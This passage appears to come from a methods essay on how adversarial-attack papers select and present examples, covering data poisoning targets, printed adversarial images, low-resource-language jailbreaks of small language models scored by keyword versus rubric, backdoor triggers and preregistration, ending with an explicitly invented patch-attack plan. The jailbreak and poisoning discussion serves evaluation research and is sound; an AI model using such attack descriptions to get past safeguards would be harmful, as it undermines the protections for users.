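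Ozbulak and colleagues suggest removing the images that are hardest and easiest to attack. Keeping only the middle half reduced the largest range from 12.5 points to 7.6. This makes the results more stable, but they no longer describe the removed images. Drawing a fixed share of images from each confidence band would also reduce the noise without leaving any band out.

### Poisoning targets and training runs

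In targeted data poisoning, the attacker wants the trained model to put one test image, the target, into a chosen wrong class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much the result depends on the target. They tried to get each of 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10 misclassified as each of the nine other classes, which made 900 attacks. For each attack they altered 1% of the training data and trained the network eight times from different random starting weights.

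The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to it. In 58.67% of attacks, the network gave the wrong class after all eight training runs, while 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020), which describes another poisoning attack, also found large differences between aeroplane pictures when the poisoned images were all frogs. Success depended more on the particular picture than on the pair of classes.

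Xu and colleagues print three pictures of cars for which the attack succeeded 22%, 90% and 99% of the time. Each car was tested with nine wrong classes and eight training runs, so 22% is 16 successes out of 72. An experimenter who was free to choose the class and the run could therefore fill a figure with successes even from the car that was hardest to attack.

Networks trained on clean data misclassified the easiest car to attack in more than 97% of the checks made during training, so a wrong label after poisoning is weak evidence that the poison caused it. Across all ten classes, the clean network already gave the target the attacker's chosen class in 1,135 of 9,000 pairings of target and class. A printed poisoning example therefore needs the clean model's prediction beside it.

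Xu and colleagues propose a score for predicting which targets will be hard to attack. The score is the share of training checks in which clean networks classify the target correctly. For aeroplanes, the attack worked 47.28% of the time on the 50 targets with the highest scores and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. The network's confidence at the end of training did not help predict difficulty. In one comparison of targets that all had high final confidence, the harder group had slightly lower confidence than the easier one.

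The contrast between extremes makes the score look more predictive than it is for ordinary targets. On 200 randomly chosen targets, its correlation with the success of the same attack was −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in success. For a second attack, the correlation was −0.511. The score also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where targets with low scores were often harder. The paper attributes this failure to networks that hadn't learned the data well enough. A researcher can't yet rely on such a score to label a target shown in a paper as typical or hard, and has to measure the success rate on many targets.

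Earlier poisoning papers often tested a single pair of classes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) note that one well-known attack mostly used frogs to poison aeroplanes and another used only ships to poison frogs. They re-ran both attacks 100 times with randomly chosen targets and classes, then tested the original pairs.

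| Attack | Original pair of classes | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 83% | 88% |

Their text describes the success rates as changing "dramatically" under random sampling, but that word is too strong for these figures. The second difference is about one standard error. Both attacks did worse on the original pairs than on the random ones, so these results give no sign that the earlier researchers picked pairs that favored their attacks. Testing one pair is still a poor basis for a general claim, because nobody could have known in advance that the original pairs would be harder.

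Other unreported choices mattered far more. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target picture left to right after the poisoning, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and convex polytope's fell from 88% to 40%. Changing the network from a variant of AlexNet to ResNet-18 lowered feature collision's success rate to 4%. Readers cannot learn this from a paper that shows one target, in the exact picture used to make the poison.

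Choosing targets at random removes the selection bias, but results from only a few targets are still noisy. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) averages its poisoning results over ten randomly selected pairs. If each pair gives one success or failure and the true success rate is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

### Photographs of printed attacks

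Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, were among the first to test whether adversarial images still fool a network after being printed. They printed clean and adversarial images, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. They ran each attack on 102 randomly chosen images to measure the average case, and separately on images they had filtered beforehand.

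Suppose an attack fools the network on 60 of 100 randomly chosen images on screen, and 45 of those 60 still fool it after being printed and photographed. The attack's success rate is 45% if all 100 images count, and 75% if only those that worked on screen count. The first figure is useful for judging the whole attack and the second for judging how well adversarial images survive printing, so readers need to know which one a paper reports. Kurakin and colleagues also define a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after the photograph, which here is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

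They took every photograph in normal indoor light with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page, but didn't carefully control the lighting, angle or distance. Software located the images using markers in the corners of each page. If it missed a marker, they discarded the whole photograph, whether or not the attack had worked. This removed 3% to 6% of the images in a typical experiment and never more than 10%.

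The result therefore covers a narrow range of views. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that these printed images seem to work only with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) follows the same procedure with a newer phone and reports that printing destroyed the changes made by two standard attacks, whereas many of the 2016 images had survived. Versions of the attacks that accounted for printing and photography worked, often reducing the network's accuracy to zero. A convincing photograph from one printer and one camera is weak evidence about another set-up, and even weaker if the experimenter took thirty photographs and published the best.

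### Answers cut short

Readers often see only the beginning of a language model's answer, and an answer can begin well but still be useless. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that translating harmful requests into languages with little training data worked about as well as other jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues tested this kind of attack on three smaller models, with 50 requests each, and scored the answers in several ways.

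The most lenient method looks for phrases of refusal and counts any answer without them as a success. Another uses a language model to apply a quality rubric. The rubric sets $r = 1$ for a refusal and $r = 0$ otherwise, rates how specific and how convincing the answer is ($s$ and $c$, each from 1 to 5), and combines them as

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

An answer counts as a success if $z$ is above 0.5, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7. The translation attack ranked first of eight attacks when judged by keywords, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), but last when judged by the rubric, with 4 in 150 (2.7%).

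Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from the model Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal and repeat the request's harmful words, so a short excerpt could easily look like compliance.

The rubric's four successes are enough to fill a figure. The chance of drawing those four at random from the 150 cases is about one in 20 million, but an experimenter who had scored all 150 could pick them out for the figure immediately.

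The judge that applied the rubric wasn't validated and may be wrong in some cases. The experiment also doesn't refute the 2023 result, because its models were much smaller than GPT-4 and may understand these languages less well. It does show that an answer without a refusal isn't enough to establish that an attack succeeded. Printing whole answers, with harmful details removed where necessary, would help readers judge for themselves.

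### When a chosen example is legitimate

Choosing an example after seeing the results is fine if the claim doesn't depend on how common the result is, as when researchers only want to show that a failure exists. Kurakin and colleagues used an example this way when they showed a phone app recognising a photograph of a washing machine but misclassifying altered versions, which they had made without access to the app's model. They presented this as a demonstration and stated that they had not studied in detail how often printed images transfer between models.

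An example can also explain a mechanism. One back-translated answer shows how a reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still give no help, and it would show this even if such answers were rare. The count of 31 out of 50 supports a separate claim, that this was the usual outcome on Vicuna. A paper that printed only the example could explain the problem but couldn't establish how much it affected the results.

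Researchers can show the best or worst case if they label it as such. The three cars are good examples because each has its success rate beside it. A caption like "representative examples" is much less useful unless the paper explains how the researchers decided what was representative.

Whether the easiest or hardest targets matter more depends on the attacker. Xu and colleagues want evaluations to concentrate on the hardest targets, since an attack that works only on easy ones may be less of a threat than its average suggests. Hard targets are the right test when the attacker needs one particular image misclassified. An attacker who can choose among many images will pick an easy one, so a defender against that attacker should look at the easiest targets, which the same paper recommends protecting first. It is therefore worth showing both extremes and a random case, as Carlini and Wagner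 did for target classes.

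## Fixing the examples before training and recording the search

The most reliable way to get a random example is to draw it before anyone knows how the attack performs on it. This takes a few lines of code and prevents an experimenter from choosing an input because the attack worked there.

### The procedure

1. Define the pool of inputs, including any filter. A filter may depend on the model's answer to the unaltered input, but not on any result of the attack.
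2. Shuffle the pool with a published random seed and split it into a tuning set and a report set, plus a training set if the attack needs one.
3. Take the first few inputs of the report set as the display examples. For a targeted attack, draw the target classes with the same seed.
4. Save the list and the code that produced it, and publish either the list or its hash before the first tuning run. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so researchers can prove later which list they saved without revealing it now.
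5. Choose the setting on the tuning set, then run it once on the report set.
6. Print all the display examples, including the failures, beside the success rate on the whole report set.

Because the display examples belong to the report set, the figure shows a small random sample of the results in the table. Even a strong attack will often fail on at least one display example, so a failure in the figure does not mean the attack is weak.

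Taking the first few items of the original file also works, provided that the file isn't sorted by topic or source. A random seed is safer, but the experimenter can still choose which seed to use. If they can guess from the model's confidence which half of the pool is easy to attack, they can find a seed that draws all four images from that half within seconds, because about one seed in sixteen does. Using 0 as the seed leaves less room for this, and using next week's lottery numbers leaves none. Publishing a hash of the list has a similar weakness, because an experimenter could hash several lists and later reveal only the most flattering one. Keeping every version in one public place prevents that.

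Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, suggest committing research plans to the project's code repository, which is quick and leaves a dated record. But in Git, the most common system for such repositories, the date comes from the researcher's own computer and is easy to change. A public registry gives better evidence of the date because somebody else supplies it.

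### What "before training" means

A per-input attack involves no training, so the experimenter must fix the examples before first running the attack on the pool, even casually with default settings. The attack is meant to optimise on each display image, but the experimenter must have chosen its settings on other images. The display images also get the same number of restarts as the rest of the report set, because extra restarts on a displayed failure would show a stronger attack than the one in the table.

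For a trained attack, the examples must be fixed before the first training run of the sweep, not just before the final attack is trained. If a team watches how its early patches do on the display photographs, it will start adjusting the patch to them, perhaps without noticing. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so putting one in the training set and the other in the report set would defeat the purpose of splitting the pool.

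Attacks that alter a model usually involve two optimisations. In targeted data poisoning, the attacker computes the poison, and the victim then trains a network on it. Before computing any poison, the experimenter should fix the test images, the wrong classes the attack aims for and the seeds of the victim's training runs. The attack should be tuned on other test images, and the poisoned networks compared with networks trained on clean data with the same seeds. In a backdoor attack, which teaches a model to misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears, the experimenter should also fix the trigger beforehand.

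Even if researchers fix their examples before training, someone who has attacked CIFAR-10 for years may remember which pictures are easy. One of the students Hofman and colleagues interviewed made the same point about familiar datasets in general. Drawing the examples at random makes that knowledge much less useful than it would be for picking them by hand, but the knowledge can still influence which dataset the team uses.

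### How much a few fixed examples prove

If all $k$ fixed examples succeed, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is above

$$0.05^{1/k}.$$

For four examples, this is the 47% limit from the previous section. The table also gives the limit when one example fails.

| Fixed examples | Lower limit if all succeed | Lower limit if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
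| 8 | 69% | 53% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

Few papers have room for 59 images, so a figure can't replace the success rate on the report set.

These limits hold only if the experimenter had no choice of run. Suppose a trained attack succeeds on half of all inputs, and the team trains it ten times with different seeds. Each run breaks all four fixed examples with probability 1/16. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

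$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 0.48.$$

With eight fixed examples, the probability falls to about 4%. Real runs tend to succeed on the same easy images, which makes extra runs less useful to someone looking for a perfect figure. If every run gave identical results, the probability for four examples would be 6%. The experimenter can't know beforehand where the actual probability lies between 6% and 48%, so the record should specify which run to display, such as the one with seed 1 or the one with the median success rate on the report set. Either way, the caption should give the number of runs.

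### Why selection is hard to detect afterwards

Researchers could instead choose their examples freely and rely on reviewers to notice a biased choice. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied whether an outside auditor could do this in a related field. A counterfactual explanation states what change to a person's data would have changed a model's decision, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned €10,000 more. Usually several such changes exist, so a bank could hide one that involves gender and present another.

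Hinns and colleagues used DiCE, a program that generates these explanations, on a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) trained on the Adult dataset. They varied the seed of the model 50 times and the seed of DiCE 50 times. They ran each of these 100 versions twice, once allowing all features to change and once excluding the sensitive ones, such as sex and marital status. This gave 200 runs, each on the same 500 people.

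Restricted runs do not always score worse on the usual quality measures, even though they leave out some of the best explanations. One such measure is the number of features that an explanation changes, where fewer is better. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run scored better than its unrestricted partner. DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, so the results depend heavily on chance, and closing off some features can even steer the search towards better explanations.

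The restricted runs did no better in the other 75 pairs, so the restriction seems to lower quality on average, and someone with all 100 pairs would notice. But an auditor normally sees one run without its partner, and changing the seed often affected the scores more than the restriction did.

Having the complete code helps only partly. In one example, the provider claimed to choose explanations that change the fewest features, but secretly avoided the sensitive ones. An auditor who repeated the procedure for the first ten people found nothing wrong, although eight of the first 100 had received a worse explanation than the stated rule would have given. At that rate, a random check of ten people would miss the deception 43% of the time. When the provider instead claimed to minimise the distance between the original and the altered data, checking ten people was enough to expose the deception,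 because two explanations rarely have exactly the same distance.

If the provider publishes the seed, an auditor can rerun the code and confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported result, but can't learn how many other seeds the provider tried first. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend declaring a set of seeds in advance or averaging over several.

A classifier's wrong label is easier to verify than an explanation, which has no single right answer. Anyone with the code and the model can run an attack on new images and find out if it works only half the time. But the argument about seeds still applies in full. Rerunning a patch attack with the published seed 17 will reproduce the same four successes, but it won't reveal sixteen earlier attempts. Measuring the perturbation won't reveal them either, because a lucky success needn't be larger than an ordinary one. Printed attacks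 are even harder to check, since readers can't retake the photographs. In practice, readers depend on the researchers to describe the search.

### Disclosing the search

Carlini and colleagues ask for all the hyperparameters of an attack and an account of how the researchers chose them, partly so that readers can see how far they adapted the attack to the defence. They don't want every result in the main text, and prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a huge one of near-duplicates. The complete record can go in an appendix or a data file. For an attack paper it should contain:

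- every setting tried, with its tuning score, or the range and sampling method if there are too many to list
- the length of each run, and which runs stopped early
- the rule for choosing the final setting, and whether the team wrote it before or after seeing the scores
- the runs left out of the results, with the reason for each
- the origin of each figure, including who or what chose the input, the setting and seed behind it, and the number of attempts.

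Omitting runs can change the reported result even when each omission seems reasonable. If the success rates of ten final runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, dropping the worst three raises the average by about 2.3 points. It is reasonable to discard a run because the disk filled up, but not because the score was disappointing. "The training looked unstable" could mean either, so it is best to define an unstable run before training starts.

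Tramèr and colleagues' paper on thirteen broken defences is a good model for this kind of disclosure. They say they chose defences that had appeared at one of three leading conferences and that each illustrated a distinct idea. If two defences seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They later found that some of the thirteen failed in similar ways but kept them all. They say in a footnote that they report every evaluation they initially selected and didn't cherry-pick by result.

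They also describe their hypotheses and experiments in the order they tried them. Most earlier papers presented only the final, successful attack, so readers couldn't learn what had failed.

Readers have to take the statement on trust, because Tramèr and colleagues don't point to a dated list. Their second criterion also relied on judgement. Thirteen successes in thirteen random draws would support a success rate above 79% among all such defences, but that calculation doesn't apply here because they chose the sample by hand. A varied sample with a clear account of its origin is still enough to support their claim that current evaluations are often inadequate.

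### What preregistration has achieved in machine learning

Fixing the examples is a small case of preregistration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the full version, in which researchers register their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a public platform that dates the entry. They follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departures. The term "preregistration" applies whether or not reviewers assess the plan. A registered report is a paper that reviewers accept based on its plan, before any results exist. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue for registered reports in natural language processing.

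NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a trial of this model at a workshop in 2020 and repeated it in 2021. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers complained that the field mainly rewards higher benchmark scores, so researchers leave out their negative results and other groups waste time repeating them. The 2020 trial led to 23 full papers, collected in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. The format is therefore workable, but we can't judge from the number of papers whether their results were more reliable than usual.

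One of the 23 was about adversarial attacks. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, Liu, Li and Chen (2020) proposed that three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements, would make a neural network harder to attack. Their plan specified two attacks, the perturbation limits, two random seeds, and 40 steps of size 0.01 for projected gradient descent. They found that none of the three features improved robustness significantly, and they published that result.

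The planned step size was a poor choice for some of the tests. At their larger limit for handwritten digits, 0.3, forty steps of 0.01 can't move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. At their smaller limit for CIFAR-10, 2/255, a single step exceeds the limit. But they also planned to tune the attack, double the number of steps and test it without a limit. An attack plan should specify how to choose a setting and leave its value open. Readers can also see where the work departed from the plan. For the test of network width, the plan covered networks with up to 50,000 hidden units, but the results extend to 200,000.

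Hofman and colleagues split their plan into two parts for the same reason. Before any training, researchers complete the first part, which covers the question, the data, the measure of success and the rival methods. After tuning but before testing, they complete the second part, which records the final model, its hyperparameters and seeds, any changes to the first part, and whether anyone has already looked at the test data.

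Hofman and colleagues tried this with six PhD students. In a 90-minute session, each student filled in both parts, built a model that predicts depression in teenagers and gave an interview. Five of the six saw benefits, and four said it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing results. Several needed reminders to commit to one option instead of listing a few. One had planned to fill in missing values with the mean and came to prefer the most common value during training, but kept to the mean because of the plan.

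After six participants filled in the form, interviewers asked what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three described steps that would have reused the test data. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that planning made the results more accurate. But a form alone is weak protection if half the people who had just filled it in would still reuse the test data.

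Two papers from 2026 give a fuller record. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained a model on computer-generated images to estimate the position and orientation of a spacecraft, then tested it on photographs of a mock-up. After a first round of review, Dolgov wrote down a prediction and a decision rule for every new experiment before opening its result. One rule counted a change only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds. More data and better features lowered the rotation error on harshly lit photographs by 0.054 radians, which was too little to count because the standard deviation was 0.031. Five of the rules led Dolgov to weaken or qualify a claim from the earlier version.

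*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) tested ideas from physics for shrinking language models. Lu keeps a catalogue from which nobody may delete a study. It held 18 finished studies, 17 of them with negative results, and the paper reports that count although it describes only five in full. Lu had also written software to block the publication of any study that hadn't been registered beforehand, but later found that the software wasn't connected to anything. Lu concludes that the date of a plan serves only as a record and doesn't block publication.

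Registration didn't protect Lu from measurement mistakes either. It prevents researchers from changing the question unnoticed, but they still have to check the data. One published result described how a model's attention to other words falls with distance, but on average 84% of the positions behind it were padding, filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. Without the padding, a different curve fitted best for most of the attention heads Lu had examined.

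### Dull, offensive and unusual examples

Random examples can be dull or leave out the case that readers care about most. Eight random draws from a set of street photographs may all show grey pavements. If 10% of the photographs show night scenes, eight draws will include none of them 43% of the time.

A stratified draw fixes this. Before the first run, the experimenter divides the pool into groups, for instance by lighting or by the model's confidence, and draws a set number of examples at random from each. The figure then no longer matches the pool's mix, so the paper has to give a success rate for each group. Suppose 90% of the pool is day scenes, and an attack succeeds on 80% of day scenes and 20% of night scenes. With four examples of each, about half of the figure would show successes, but the rate over the whole pool is 74%.

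It is best to remove offensive or private material from the pool, under a written rule, before drawing the examples. If an attack on a language model produces a harmful answer to a fixed request, researchers can black out the dangerous parts and keep the example in its place. Replacing the example without saying so would reintroduce selection.

Researchers can also add as many hand-picked examples as they like if they label them. A one-line label such as "Chosen after seeing the results, to show the patch failing at close range" is enough to avoid misleading readers.

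A more serious worry, raised by one of the students, is that preregistration would limit creativity by restricting exploration. Much of the work of breaking a defence does consist of trying things that nobody could have listed in advance, but this exploration needs only the tuning inputs. The team can try any loss, look at any tuning image and change its approach as often as it likes, as long as it doesn't open the report set. Another student worried that the protocol would have ruled out an earlier discovery about language models, then realised that the work had been exploratory and so didn't need a plan. An attack paper that claims only that a failure exists doesn't need one either. If exploration suggests a more general claim, the team can then write a plan and draw new examples from inputs it hasn't used.

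### A plan for a patch attack

Suppose a team has a new way of training printed patches that hide people from a person detector and wants to compare it with an existing method. The plan and results below are invented.

1. **Draw.** The pool is 2,000 photographs of different scenes, each showing one person whom the detector finds when there is no patch. The team shuffles them with seed 0 and uses 1,200 for training, 300 for tuning and 500 for the report set. The first eight in the report set are the display examples.
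2. **First record.** Before any training, the team publishes the lists, the size and position of the patch, and the definition of success, which is that the detector's confidence stays below 0.5. It also publishes the settings to try, five learning rates at each of four smoothness weights, and 48 camera positions for the printed tests (four distances, four angles and three kinds of lighting).
3. **Tuning.** A full training run takes three hours, so 20 settings for each of the two methods take 120 hours. The team runs them all at full length, because short trials can favour the wrong setting. For each smoothness weight, it keeps the learning rate with the most successes on the tuning photographs. It prints the resulting four patches for each method and photographs them in a corridor. The weight with the most successes wins, and the paper plots all four.
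4. **Second record.** The team publishes the chosen settings before opening the report set. It then trains each method five more times, with seeds 1 to 5, which takes another 30 hours. The record names seed 1 as the run to print and display.
5. **Final test.** The team tests all ten patches on the 500 report photographs. It prints the two patches from seed 1 and photographs them in a car park from the 48 positions, counting blurred pictures too. A random pattern of the same size goes through the same tests, because covering part of a person may be enough to hide them.

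| Patch | Average success on 500 photographs | Lowest and highest run | Printed, seed 1 | Fixed examples, seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 68% | 63% to 73% | 25 of 48 | 5 of 8 |
| Existing method | 59% | 55% to 64% | 22 of 48 | 5 of 8 |
| Random pattern | 7% | one pattern | 3 of 48 | 1 of 8 |

The new method is better on the report photographs, where the two ranges barely overlap. In the printed test it leads by only three photographs out of 48, so the team can't claim that it works better in print.

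The eight fixed examples are too few to show which method is better. With true success rates of 68% and 59%, the weaker patch would do at least as well as the stronger one on eight independent examples about 45% of the time. Five successes out of eight, taken alone, support only the claim that the success rate is above 29%. The figure is still useful because readers can see what the patch looks like and the kinds of scene in which it fails. It shows all eight photographs in the order they were drawn, with this caption: "First eight report photographs (seed 0), patch from run 1 of 5. Three failures. Average success over five runs on all 500 photographs: 68%."
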